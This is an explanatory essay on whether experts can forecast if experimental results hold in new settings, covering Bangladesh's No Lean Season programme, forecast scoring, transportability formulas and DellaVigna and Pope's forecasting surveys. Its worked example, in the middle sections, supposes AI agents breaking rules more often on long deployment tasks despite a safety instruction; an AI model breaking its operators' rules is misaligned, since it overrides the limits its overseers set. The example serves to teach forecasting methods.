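# Can experts predict whether an experimental result will hold in a new setting?

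## What an expert forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

An expert forecast is a prediction of a research result, usually a number, that a researcher or practitioner records before knowing the result. Social scientists have collected many of these forecasts since about 2015, some through a website called the Social Science Prediction Platform (SSPP), and can score them once the results arrive. The scores are relevant to the old problem in applied research of deciding whether to pay for an intervention that worked in one place in another place where no one has studied it yet.

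### A programme that worked in its pilots

In northern Bangladesh, food is expensive and farm work is scarce in the months before the main rice harvest. A programme called No Lean Season offered landless households enough money to send one member elsewhere to look for work. In two pilot experiments, in 2008 and 2014, such an offer raised the share of households sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points, from a base of about 35%, according to *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023).

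In December 2016 the foundation Good Ventures, on the advice of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave about $1.7 million towards expanding No Lean Season. GiveWell (2017) listed external validity among its worries and thought the programme would probably look less cost-effective as more evidence came in. It also forecast a 65% chance that No Lean Season would be one of its top charities at the end of that year's giving season.

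The forecast came true. GiveWell put the programme on its list in November 2017, before the results of that year's trial arrived. The trial was the first of the programme at large scale, and it found no significant rise in migration, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* (2018). In 2018 Mitchell and colleagues measured a gain of 12 points in the original pilot districts and none in neighbouring districts, where households looked similar in income, education, size and migration history. Evidence Action, the nonprofit behind the programme, announced in 2019 that it was shutting the programme down.

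GiveWell's forecast came true, but it was a forecast of GiveWell's own decision, and it could come true even if the effect on migration vanished. A forecast about whether a result will hold in a new setting has to name the quantity that might change. GiveWell has since made comparisons closer to this. *Looking Back to Give Better* (GiveWell, 2026) reports that staff had expected about half of people to use chlorine dispensers installed at village water points, but roughly a sixth did. Staff also judged that a vaccination programme in Nigeria had averted about twice as many deaths as they had predicted, so their predictions were not always too optimistic.

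### Effects, settings and forecasts

A treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome. If the intervention is an offer made to households, Y(1) is what a household would do with the offer and Y(0) is what it would do without it. Nobody can observe both for the same household, so researchers assign the offer at random and estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], by comparing the average outcomes of the two groups.

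Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of its spread, to make effects in different units easier to compare, such as percentage points of migration and marks on a school test. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 35% base rate, the SD is √(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.48. The pilot effects in Bangladesh are therefore roughly 0.5 to 0.8 SD, and the 12 percentage points from 2018 are 0.25 SD.

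The source setting is where someone measured an effect, and the target setting is where someone wants to know whether it holds. External validity is the extent to which the effect holds in the target setting. In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2018) measure it as the error in predicting the effect in a target setting from evidence gathered elsewhere. This measure allows a hunch and a statistical model to be scored on the same scale.

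Prediction errors of this kind arise when the settings differ in an effect modifier, a feature of people, tasks or places that changes the size of the effect. In Bangladesh, one likely modifier was how the lender managed its staff. Mitchell and colleagues argue that loan officers, whose employer judged them by the number of loans they made, steered offers towards households that already planned to send a migrant. Such a loan counts towards the officer's performance but does not increase migration. A forecaster who looked only at the households would have had no reason to expect this problem.

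The same gap between settings exists for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to work toward a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction along the way. Most findings about them come from test environments, but the important decisions are about open deployment, where agents do real tasks with real people and systems.

Transportability theory gives formal conditions for calculating a target effect from source data, but it needs measurements of the modifiers, which are usually missing. In *Forecasting Research Results*, the economist Eva Vivalt, one of the platform's founders, argues for asking people instead. An analyst would be lucky to find five studies of a given intervention, she argues, and might have hundreds of variables that could explain why their results differ. A regression with so few data points and so many variables will fit noise. In her view, people combine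 what they have seen in ways they would find hard to explain, and their guesses are worth collecting as long as they carry some information. Researchers usually use a pooled forecast, the average or median of many people's forecasts of the same result, because individual errors in opposite directions cancel, although errors that everyone shares remain.

### Three different things to forecast

Studies of expert forecasting set their forecasters at least three tasks, and a good record at one of them says little about the others.

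To forecast a new study, the forecaster reads a description of the treatment and the outcome and estimates the effect before the study runs. Most questions on the SSPP are of this type. The forecaster may well draw on similar studies from elsewhere, but the new result need not be expected to match any single earlier one. An error could therefore come from misunderstanding the treatment as easily as from misunderstanding the setting.

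Someone forecasting a replication knows the published result and gives the probability that a repeat of the experiment will agree with it. Because the people running the repeat try to match the original as closely as they can, the forecaster mostly has to judge whether the first result was real or a product of small samples and selective publication. A psychologist can be good at this without being able to predict whether a real result from Ohio would hold in Lahore.

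Forecasting a transfer means predicting whether and how a known effect will change when the people, the place or the task changes. The forecaster knows the source result and what will differ in the new setting. Only this kind of forecast directly tests informal transport.

The third kind of evidence is scarce. Founders Pledge's *Replicability and Generalisability*, a guide from a charity that advises donors, says external validity probably matters more to an intervention's success than the reliability of the original study, but finds far less evidence about it. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, collected 104 papers containing human forecasts of research results. When presenting the work, they gave performance figures for choosing between policies and for predicting replications, but mentioned generalisability only in a closing list of further possible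 uses.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose clinics in one city have tested five reminder messages to patients, and clinics in a second city are about to test the same five. An expert sees the results from the first city and forecasts those in the second. The numbers below are invented percentage-point changes in the share of patients who keep their appointments.

| Message | Effect in source city | Expert's forecast for target city | Actual effect in target city |
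|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 12 | 6 |

*Correct sign* is the share of treatments for which the expert correctly forecasts whether the effect is positive or negative. The expert gets five out of five, including message A, which helped in the first city and backfired in the second. The measure is crude, since someone who always predicted a benefit would get four. Still, experts sometimes get the sign wrong, and they can do so even when they predict one of the outcomes correctly. Evans and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers handed in "lost" wallets and counted how many came back. Economists expected people to return 69% of the empty wallets and 66% of those holding $94. The second figure was exactly right, but people returned only 39% of the empty wallets. The money therefore raised the return rate by 27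 points, whereas the economists had expected it to lower the rate by 3.

*Correct ranking* means that the forecasts put the treatments in the right order. Five treatments make ten pairs, and the expert orders all ten correctly. Researchers often summarise ranking accuracy as a rank-order correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

*Correlation* in the ordinary sense measures how closely forecasts and results lie along a rising straight line. It is also exactly 1 here, and would still be 1 if the expert had multiplied every forecast by ten or added fifty to each.

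*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The expert's misses are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 points, so the mean absolute error is 2.8 points, which is larger than the average effect in the target city (2.4 points). Some studies square the misses before averaging them, which gives large misses more weight. For yes-or-no events, such as whether a replication succeeds, this measure is called the Brier score. It uses the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

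*Calibration slope* is how much the actual effect rises, on average, when the forecast rises by one unit. It is the number *b* in the best-fitting line

actual effect = *a* + *b* × forecast.

In the table, *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 0. The expert ranked the messages perfectly but forecast twice the true effect for each one. A slope below 1 means that the differences between forecasts are too large, and multiplying these forecasts by 0.5 would make them all exact. The slope doesn't detect a constant error. Someone who added three points to every true effect would have a slope of 1 but be too optimistic every time, so studies also report the average error, or bias.

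Whether the doubling matters depends on the decision. A clinic that can use only one message needs only the ranking, and this expert's forecasts would lead it to choose E, whereas the source results would have led it to choose D. A clinic deciding whether 12 extra kept appointments per hundred would pay for the system also needs the size of the effect, and the real gain would be only about half that. It can correct the forecast only if it knows the slope, and estimating the slope requires a record of earlier forecasts and their results. Real forecasts show something of this pattern. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) find that forecasters overestimate effects on average for studies on the SSPP, but that the average forecast predicts the actual effect quite well.

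### What a forecaster has to beat

An error of 2.8 points has to be judged against what a forecaster with no expertise would have scored. The simplest such forecast is that every effect is zero. Its errors in the table equal the actual effects, which also average 2.8 points. The averages match because forecasting twice the actual effect produces the same size of error as forecasting zero. Forecasting more than twice the effect produces a larger error.

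Expert forecasts have often been less accurate than a forecast of zero effect. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists across five studies with those of mechanical rules. In one study, 90 practitioners forecast the effects of 53 programmes meant to get gym members to exercise more. They expected an average gain of 2.5 visits a week, but the actual gain was about one visit every six weeks. Their mean squared error was 6.02, against 0.03 for a forecast of zero. In another study, 24 academics expected text messages encouraging flu vaccination to produce 4.5 more vaccinations per hundred people, but the trial found 2.1. Their squared error was 64, against 4.8 for a forecast of zero.

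The forecasts in the two studies failed for different reasons. Mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. In the gym study, the forecasters' shared over-optimism accounts for about nine-tenths of the total, so averaging their forecasts would hardly have helped. In the flu study, it accounts for about a tenth. The rest probably comes largely from a few wild guesses in a small group, and averaging would reduce their effect. Even then, the academics' average forecast was more than twice the true effect and would have been slightly less accurate than a forecast of zero. But forecasting zero for every programme would not help a gym chain choose which of the 53 to run.

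A better-informed baseline is the average effect found in earlier studies of similar interventions. Vivalt reports that someone who uses a database of past evaluations to predict the effect in a new study should expect to miss by more than 100% of the effect. A lack of data does not fully explain this error, since the database behind her published work, as Collins describes it in *Generalisability*, held 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of intervention. Published averages also tend to be too high, because striking results are more likely to be published. When Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026), in *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, corrected for this selection in several fields of economics, the mean effect shrank to between 12% and 21% of the simple average. An expert who beats the uncorrected average may therefore have done so only by allowing for this selection.

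For transfer the right baseline is the no-change forecast, the prediction that the effect in the target setting equals the effect already measured in the source setting. A forecast for a new setting has two parts:

forecast = source effect + expected change.

Anyone can copy the source effect from the paper, so the expert's judgement about the two settings is entirely in the expected change. Comparing the forecast with zero or with the field's average also gives the expert credit for the copying. Comparing it with a no-change forecast, which sets the expected change to zero, removes that credit. In the table, the no-change forecast is off by 1.4 points on average, half the expert's error, although it gets the sign of A wrong and wrongly ranks D above E. This expert understood how the cities differed, but would have predicted the sizes of the effects more accurately by repeating the source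 effects.

Predicting that an effect will not change is a baseline, but often a poor prediction. For Bangladesh, it would have given 25 to 40 points, and any adviser who guessed 15 would have been much closer. It also carries over any luck in the source result. An effect that attracted attention because it was large is probably somewhat overestimated, so a stricter baseline shrinks it first. Bowen did something similar for psychology replications, using a regression that predicted each replication from the size of the original effect. The regression's Brier score was 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the psychologists and 0.25 for a constant answer of 50% (lower is better). He concedes that the comparison was unfair, because the regression used replication results that the psychologists had not seen.

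Chance also affects the target data, so two studies of the same effect will produce different numbers. DellaVigna and Pope (2019), in *Stability of Experimental Results*, accounted for this in their version of the no-change forecast. They had paid online workers to tap two keys under 15 different incentives, and they asked 55 experts how similar the ranking of the incentives would be in different groups of people. To estimate the correlation they would see if nothing changed, they repeatedly split the workers at random and compared the halves. The rankings correlated at about 0.95 rather than 1 because of chance alone. They gave the experts this kind of benchmark wherever they could calculate it. The experts' forecasts were well below it, averaging 0.73 across splits by sex, education and age. The actual correlations were 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98.

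## How a forecast stands in for a formal transport argument

Transportability theory offers a way to calculate the change an expert expects between a source setting and a target setting. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), the computer scientists who developed the theory, complain that most writing on the subject lists "threats", or things that could go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions under which a result would carry over. They argue that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions attract criticism. Most expert forecasts rest on unstated assumptions of this kind.

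### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the results of a treatment separately for each age group. Someone wants to know the effect in New York City, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the New York result is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

P is a probability in the source setting (Los Angeles) and P\* is a probability in the target setting (New York). The outcome is y, the treatment is x, and the vertical bar means "given". The notation do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in an experiment, rather than people choosing x for themselves. The effect modifier z is age, and Σ_z means summing over all its values. The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there received treatment x. The right side averages the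 Los Angeles results for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. To get a treatment effect, an analyst applies the formula with and without the treatment and subtracts the second result from the first.

The only information needed from New York is P\*(z), the age distribution, which a census can supply. Nobody has to run an experiment there.

The formula's validity depends on a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Pearl and Bareinboim add square nodes, labelled S, that point to every variable whose causes might differ between the two settings, and call the result a selection diagram. In this example, an S points to age. No S points to the outcome, which represents the main assumption that the age-specific effects are the same in both cities. An analyst who didn't know what the cities share would have to draw an S pointing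 to every variable, and the Los Angeles trial would then be useless for New York.

For more complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a correct formula whenever one exists. Someone who knows the two settings still has to draw the diagram.

That knowledge matters because the same data can arise whether or not a result needs adjusting. Suppose the trial had recorded language skills, which vary with age, but not age itself. New Yorkers' scores might differ because New Yorkers are older, in which case the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. Or people in the two cities might be the same ages, but New Yorkers might learn the language earlier. The Los Angeles result would then apply unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would create an error. The formula also fails if the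 treatment changes z, for example when z is a blood marker that a drug raises. The weights must then come from the marker's distribution among people who get the drug, P\*(z | do(x)).

### Two experts with the same forecast

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a safety instruction not to break certain rules. Tests measure how often the agent breaks a rule with and without the instruction. The numbers in this example are invented.

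| Task length | Rule-breaking without instruction | Rule-breaking with instruction | Reduction | Share of test tasks | Share of deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 70% | 20% |
| Long | 30% | 28% | 2 points | 30% | 80% |

In the tests, the instruction reduces rule-breaking by an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 percentage points. For deployment, the transport formula gives a rule-breaking rate of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 28 = 23.4% with the instruction and 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30 = 27% without it. The reduction is 3.6 points, less than half the test result, even though the instruction works equally well on each kind of task in both settings.

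Suppose the company later also finds 3.6. Two experts made forecasts beforehand. Ana ran the tests and knows both effects, but she has never seen how customers use the agent and assumes that half of their tasks are short. She forecasts 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.0. Ben works with the customers and knows that only 20% of their tasks are short, but he thinks the instruction cuts rule-breaking on long tasks by 5 points. He forecasts 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.0.

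Both are 2.4 points too high, and both beat the no-change forecast of 7.6, which is off by 4 points. Anyone scoring the bare numbers would rate Ana and Ben as equally good. To separate their mistakes, write *e*(z) for the true effect at task length z and *p*(z) for the true share of such tasks in deployment, and put a hat on each quantity to show what the expert believed. Then

forecast − truth = Σ_z *e*(z)[*p̂*(z) − *p*(z)] + Σ_z *p̂*(z)[*ê*(z) − *e*(z)].

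The sum containing *p̂* − *p* is the error about the mix of tasks, and the sum containing *ê* − *e* is the error about the effects. Ana's mix error is 10 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 2.4, and her effect error is zero. Ben's mix error is zero, and his effect error is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

Ana could correct her forecast by looking at usage logs, and Ben could correct his by looking up the test results for long tasks. But if Ben had a reason to think that long tasks in deployment differ from long tasks in the tests, only an experiment in deployment could show whether they do. If Ana and Ben were told that another customer's tasks were all long, Ana would correctly forecast 2 points, while Ben would forecast 5.

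A perfect forecast can also rest on mistaken assumptions. For example, an expert would forecast exactly 3.6 points after assuming an even mix of short and long tasks, with effects of 6 points on short tasks and 1.2 on long ones.

### When measured differences are not enough

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, split real differences between settings in much the same way, into the change in people's measured traits, which corresponds to Ana's mix of tasks, and the change in the effect among people with the same traits. They used 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories ran the same psychology experiments, and tried to predict each site's result from another's. Adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology did not work well. The adjusted 95% prediction intervals contained the target result less than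 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals with no adjustment. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which measured traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

Jin and colleagues did find a pattern in the part that the traits left unexplained. On a standardised scale, the change in effects was usually no larger than the change in traits. This gives some support to an expert who trusts a result less when the new population looks less familiar. But they limit the finding to settings like these, where laboratories try to copy each other. They would not expect it to hold if one study recruited students and the next only middle-aged people.

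In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, the philosopher Donal Khosrowi (2019) explains why adjustment can fail. In a simple model, the effect of a treatment is *b* + *gW*, where *W* is a modifier and *g* is how strongly it changes the effect. Reweighting corrects for a different distribution of *W*, but it assumes that *g* is the same in both places. In Khosrowi's example, *W* is extra teaching outside class. In one school system, it might help pupils get more from their lessons. In another, classmates might look down on pupils who need it, making lessons less effective for those pupils. *g* then has a different sign in the second system, so reweighting by how many pupils get extra teaching doesn't correct the prediction. Adjustment can also fail because a whole causal pathway is missing in the target.

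Researchers could check *g* by running an experiment in the target, but that experiment would measure the treatment effect directly and make the source study redundant. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi suggests that economists may need qualitative evidence to escape it. This is probably the best argument for asking experts, since some of them have such evidence. For example, someone who had watched the loan officers at work in Bangladesh might have had it.

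Data from more places help, but they may not determine the effect in a new place. Suppose one country has low interest rates and small loans, another has high rates and large loans, and a microcredit programme's effect differs by 1.2 units between them. The two results show the combined influence of rates and loan size, but not the influence of each, so they do not determine the effect in a country with high rates and small loans. An analyst who believes that neither feature can account for more than 1 unit of the difference can combine that belief with the data to conclude that the interest rate accounts for between 0.2 and 1 unit.

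Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) faced this problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* when they set aside the result of one of seven countries' microcredit experiments and tried to predict it from the other six. Six countries allow five independent comparisons, but the model had nine terms for interest rates, loan sizes, promotion and their combinations. The six experiments would have left at least four combinations of those terms undetermined, however many households each had included.

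They therefore added assumptions one at a time. For Bosnia, they first capped the influence of each term and then assumed that more expensive credit does not make access to credit more beneficial. The range of possible effects on household revenue was still about 4,390 units wide and included both gains and losses. They then assumed that no combination of features matters more than any single feature, which narrowed the range to between 37 and 127. The actual estimate was 80. In Morocco, where the estimate was 81, the same assumptions left a range from −1,653 to 4,763.

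The Bosnian success was fragile, since allowing for sampling error widened the range to between −1,070 and 1,407, and weakening the last assumption left even the direction of the effect uncertain. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend reporting how much each assumption narrows the range. An economist who forecasts a single number for Bosnia also has to make assumptions that narrow the range, usually without listing them.

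### Structured speculation

In *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (2017), Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang and Erik Snowberg proposed recording such assumptions through "structured speculation", in which experimenters write down where else they expect their result to hold and why. According to a World Bank blog post on the proposal, they should label the speculation as such, cover external validity systematically, and make claims precise enough for later evidence to contradict. Ana might write, "I expect a reduction of 6 points, because half of customers' tasks are short and the effect at each length will match the tests." If the forecast proved wrong, usage logs would show which part was mistaken.

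Banerjee and his co-authors argue that advice about other settings is unavoidably subjective. A randomised experiment can persuade readers who began with different beliefs, because enough data will bring their estimates of the source effect closer together. But more source data won't resolve a disagreement about how the target differs. Suppose two readers accept Ana's test results and Ben's figures on the mix of tasks. One expects long tasks in deployment to respond as they did in the tests, and forecasts 3.6. The other expects the instruction to have no effect on customers' long tasks, and forecasts 2.0. More test tasks would not give either reader a reason to change their forecast. Dehejia and colleagues similarly write that with only a handful of studies, external validity is "mostly a matter of theoretical speculation".

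One objection is that these forecasts let bias back in. Researchers randomise partly to keep their hopes from influencing the result, and someone who has spent years on an intervention may be too ready to believe it will work elsewhere. Readers may also trust the speculation too much because it appears alongside experimental results, though labelling it as speculation helps. Requiring precise forecasts helps curb researchers' optimism, but only if somebody eventually runs a study that could prove the forecasts wrong.

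Authors may have little reason to risk being publicly wrong. Chassang and Kapon point out in *Designing Randomized Controlled Trials with External Validity in Mind* that some research practices have high social value but low private returns. Structured speculation looks like one of them, since later researchers and policymakers get most of the benefit.

Even if a paper leaves out speculation about other settings, a ministry that reads it still has to judge whether the result applies to its own schools or clinics. The ministry may know less than the experimenters about why the programme worked. If the experimenters record their speculation, the ministry at least has something to check.

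Researchers can also limit the influence of a biased judge. Finan and Pouzo, in *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity*, treat earlier experiments, expert opinions and the experimenter's own introspection as separate sources of prior belief. They turn each source into a statistical model and weight each model by its probability given the data, so a source that predicts badly loses influence as results arrive. This can't help with a decision made before any results arrive. The philosophers of economics Favereau and Nagatsu (2020) would instead add laboratory and behavioural experiments to field trials, to learn more about the mechanisms behind an effect. That could replace some of the speculation with evidence, though someone would still have to judge whether the mechanism operates in the target setting.

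Researchers can also use judgement before an experiment begins, when they choose where to run it. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (2024) describes a method for choosing sites across Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, intended to make the results informative about the places left out. The method combines an economic model, pilot data and prior judgements about how similar the effects are likely to be.

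### What averaging removes

The split of mean squared error that explained the gym and flu forecasts can be rearranged to give the squared error of a pooled forecast:

(average forecast − truth)² = average of (forecast − truth)² − variance of the forecasts.

Each forecaster's error is the difference between their forecast and the average forecast, plus the difference between the average forecast and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over forecasters gives the variance of the forecasts, the squared error of the average forecast, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the forecasts' differences from their average sum to zero.

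Suppose three experts forecast the effect of the safety instruction in deployment, where the truth is 3.6. Their average forecast is 6.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared distance from average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 16 |
| 6 | 5.76 | 0 |
| 10 | 40.96 | 16 |
| **Average** | **16.43** | **10.67** |

The squared error of the pooled forecast is 16.43 − 10.67 = 5.76, about a third of the average expert's. Since a variance is never negative, the pooled forecast's squared error can never exceed the experts' average. *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) states this guarantee as a comparison between using the average and deferring to a randomly chosen member of the group, with the average being better in expectation. The pooled forecast may still be worse than the best member's. Here the expert who said 2 was closer to the truth, but nobody could have known that in advance.

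*Parallel axes and wise crowds*, which credits the political scientist Scott Page with the result, concludes that more variance is always better, but this is true only if the average individual error stays the same. A wild guess increases the variance without necessarily adding information. If the expert who said 10 had said 16, the variance would have risen from 10.67 to 34.67, but the average squared error would have risen from 16.43 to 54.03. The pooled forecast would have been 8, with a squared error of 19.36.

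To see how far a shared error limits the gain, suppose each forecast equals the truth plus a shared error of 2.4 points plus an independent personal error with a variance of 10. The expected squared error of an average of *k* forecasts is then

2.4² + 10/*k*.

The expected squared error of the average forecast is 15.76 for one forecaster, 6.76 for ten and 5.86 for a hundred, and it never falls below 5.76. *Model averaging with heterogeneous predictors* derives the same pattern for statistical models. When the models have roughly the same bias, averaging them reduces only the variance.

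Shared errors are a particular danger in forecasts about new settings, because the forecasters have often read the same paper and know equally little about the target. If a hundred experts knew only Ana's test results and all assumed an even mix of tasks, their pooled forecast would be 6.0, the same as hers. Forecasters on the SSPP also share a tendency to overestimate effects, though shrinking their forecasts can reduce this error if the overestimate is consistent enough.

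Averaging Ana's and Ben's forecasts doesn't help either. Both said 6.0, so the variance is zero, even though each knew what the other had wrong. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning: Do Not Just Average Predictions* argues that a simple average is almost never the right summary of different predictions, and that a good summary depends on understanding why they differ. Ana's and Ben's reasons matter even though their predictions are identical. Someone who asked for those reasons could combine Ana's effects with Ben's mix of tasks and get the correct answer, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6.

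## Surveys about a single experiment

When many people forecast the same experiment, researchers can separate the errors most forecasters share from individual errors, and check whether senior or specialised experts do better. DellaVigna and Pope ran a survey of this kind before their study, discussed above, of how incentives rank in different groups of people. They describe the survey in two papers, one about the forecasters and one about the incentives.

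### The experiment and what the experts knew

In May 2015, 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, spent ten minutes pressing the "a" and "b" keys in turn. Each pair of presses scored a point, and everyone received $1 for taking part. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, randomly assigned the workers to 18 treatments, with about 550 people in each. The treatments differed in little more than one paragraph of the instructions.

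That July, DellaVigna and Pope asked 314 economists and psychologists to forecast the average score in 15 of the treatments, and 208 gave a full set of forecasts. The experts could read the instructions and try the task. They also saw the average scores in the other three treatments: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with 10 cents per 100 points. Five experts drawn at random would receive up to $1,000 each, and larger errors would reduce the prize. DellaVigna and Pope did not look at the results of the 15 treatments until they had collected the forecasts.

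The experts were forecasting the results of a new study, not whether an existing result would hold in a new setting. They also had three results from the same task and the same pool of workers, which is more information than most people have when they judge whether a programme will work in a new country.

| Treatment | Actual score | Experts' average forecast | Forecast minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
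| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 2,057 | −75 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 | −226 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 1,894 | −13 |
| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,918 | 1,997 | +79 |
| Gift of 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 | 1,709 | +107 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in two weeks | 2,004 | 1,933 | −71 |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in four weeks | 1,970 | 1,895 | −75 |
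| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 | 1,955 | −181 |
| 40 cents, lost if below 2,000 points | 2,155 | 2,002 | −153 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 | 2,007 | −181 |
| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 | 1,967 | +71 |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 1,941 | −36 |
| Told that many others passed 2,000 points | 1,848 | 1,877 | +29 |
| Promised a comparison with others afterwards | 1,761 | 1,850 | +89 |
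| Asked to try as hard as they could | 1,740 | 1,757 | +17 |

The pooled forecast missed by 94 points on average, or about 5% of the average score. That percentage makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the experts already knew that workers scored 1,521 points with no bonus. The 15 treatments raised scores by an average of 420 points above that level, so the average miss was about 22% of the average treatment effect. The forecasts were still good. Their correlation with actual scores was 0.77, and the calibration slope works out at about 1.1, so the differences between the forecasts were about the right size. (DellaVigna and Pope give a slope of 0.53, but theirs is for predicting the forecast from the result.) The experts slightly underestimated the average gain, which they expected to be 379 points.

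### Which treatments they misjudged

The experts made their largest error on the bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points. In some earlier experiments, a very small payment had made people work less than no payment, perhaps because they found it insulting. About 35% of the experts expected this to happen again and forecast a score below the no-bonus score of 1,521. Workers offered the bonus scored 24% more than those with no bonus.

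The three scores that the experts had seen were enough to predict this. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, describe a worker who chooses a number of points, *e*, by weighing pay against effort. If the cost of effort rises as a power of *e*, the worker chooses

*e* = ((*s* + *p*)/*k*)^(1/γ),

where *p* is the pay per point, *s* is the motivation to work without pay, and *k* and γ describe how quickly the task becomes tiring. Three known scores determine the three unknowns *s*, *k* and γ. The estimate of *s* was tiny, so for paid workers the formula implies that multiplying the pay by ten always multiplies the score by the same factor. Going from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points multiplied it by 2,175/2,029, or 1.072. Cutting the pay to a tenth of a cent should then give 2,029/1.072 = 1,893 points. The actual score was 1,883, and the experts' average forecast was 1,657.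 For the 4-cent bonus, the formula gives 2,116, which is also closer to the actual score than the experts' forecast.

The formula assumes that workers respond to small payments in the same way as to larger ones. Many experts instead seem to have relied on a result from other tasks. DellaVigna and Pope point out that workers may not have found pressing two keys rewarding, so they may have had little enjoyment to lose when offered a small payment. If so, enjoyment of the task was an effect modifier, and these experts didn't allow for it.

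They made smaller mistakes elsewhere. They underestimated the effect of all three bonuses for reaching 2,000 points, expected the unconditional gift to add 188 points when it added 81, and expected a tenfold larger donation to the Red Cross to add 103 points when it added 11. They also expected a 1% chance of $1 to motivate people slightly more than a 50% chance of 2 cents, but it motivated them less. However, the pooled forecast correctly ranked all six treatments that gave workers no personal reward for scoring more.

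To see whether the experts could have looked up the answers, DellaVigna and Pope collected 42 papers with treatments similar to eight of their own. Predictions based on the average published effects had more than twice the error of the experts' pooled forecasts, and giving more weight to highly cited papers made the predictions worse. The experts' forecasts therefore added information beyond the published record, although only one of the papers had used comparable online workers. The papers were more accurate than the experts about the Red Cross donations, correctly implying that the size of the donation would hardly matter.

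### One expert or many

Individual experts missed by 169 points on average. The pooled forecast missed by 93 or 94 and was more accurate than 96% of them. Someone who forecast 1,908, the average of the three known scores, for every treatment would have missed by 129 points, less than the average expert but more than the pooled forecast. The typical expert could still rank the treatments to some extent, with a rank-order correlation of 0.41, which is impossible when every treatment gets the same forecast.

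The split of squared error in the previous section shows how much the averaging achieved. The experts' average squared error was 49,822 and that of their pooled forecast was 12,606, so disagreement between experts accounted for the other 37,216, or three-quarters of the total. A random group of *k* experts should then have an expected squared error of

12,606 + 37,216/*k*.

For five experts this is 20,049. DellaVigna and Pope drew 1,500 random groups of five from their data and got an average of 20,081. The absolute error was 114 points for groups of five and 99 for groups of twenty, so most of the benefit came from the first few people.

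The pooled forecast was much less impressive on any one treatment. On average, 37% of experts came closer to the result, and more than half did for each of the three 2,000-point bonuses. But the experts who beat the pooled forecast usually changed from one treatment to the next.

### Credentials and track records

Senior professors and experts who had published on the question did not make more accurate forecasts than other experts. Associate professors' errors were 24 points larger than those of assistant professors, and full professors' were 16 points larger, though these gaps shrank and lost statistical significance once DellaVigna and Pope controlled for citations and field. Experts with more citations were no more accurate. Experts who had written a paper on a treatment's topic had errors 7 points larger on that treatment. This difference could easily be chance, but the data rule out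 an improvement of more than about 9 points. Experts who had used Mechanical Turk in their own research did no better than those who hadn't.

Credentials probably revealed little about skill because the experts differed little in it. Everyone had the same three scores to work from, and behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists made similar forecasts with many of the same mistakes. Most differences between experts were inconsistent from treatment to treatment, so a curriculum vitae could not predict them. It seems less likely that famous professors rushed the survey, since they did not finish it faster, and adjusting for time and care left the estimates almost unchanged.

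DellaVigna and Pope also gave the survey to students and to online workers who had not taken part in the original experiment.

| Forecasters | Average individual error | Error of pooled forecast | Average individual rank correlation | Rank correlation of pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 147 economics PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
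| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

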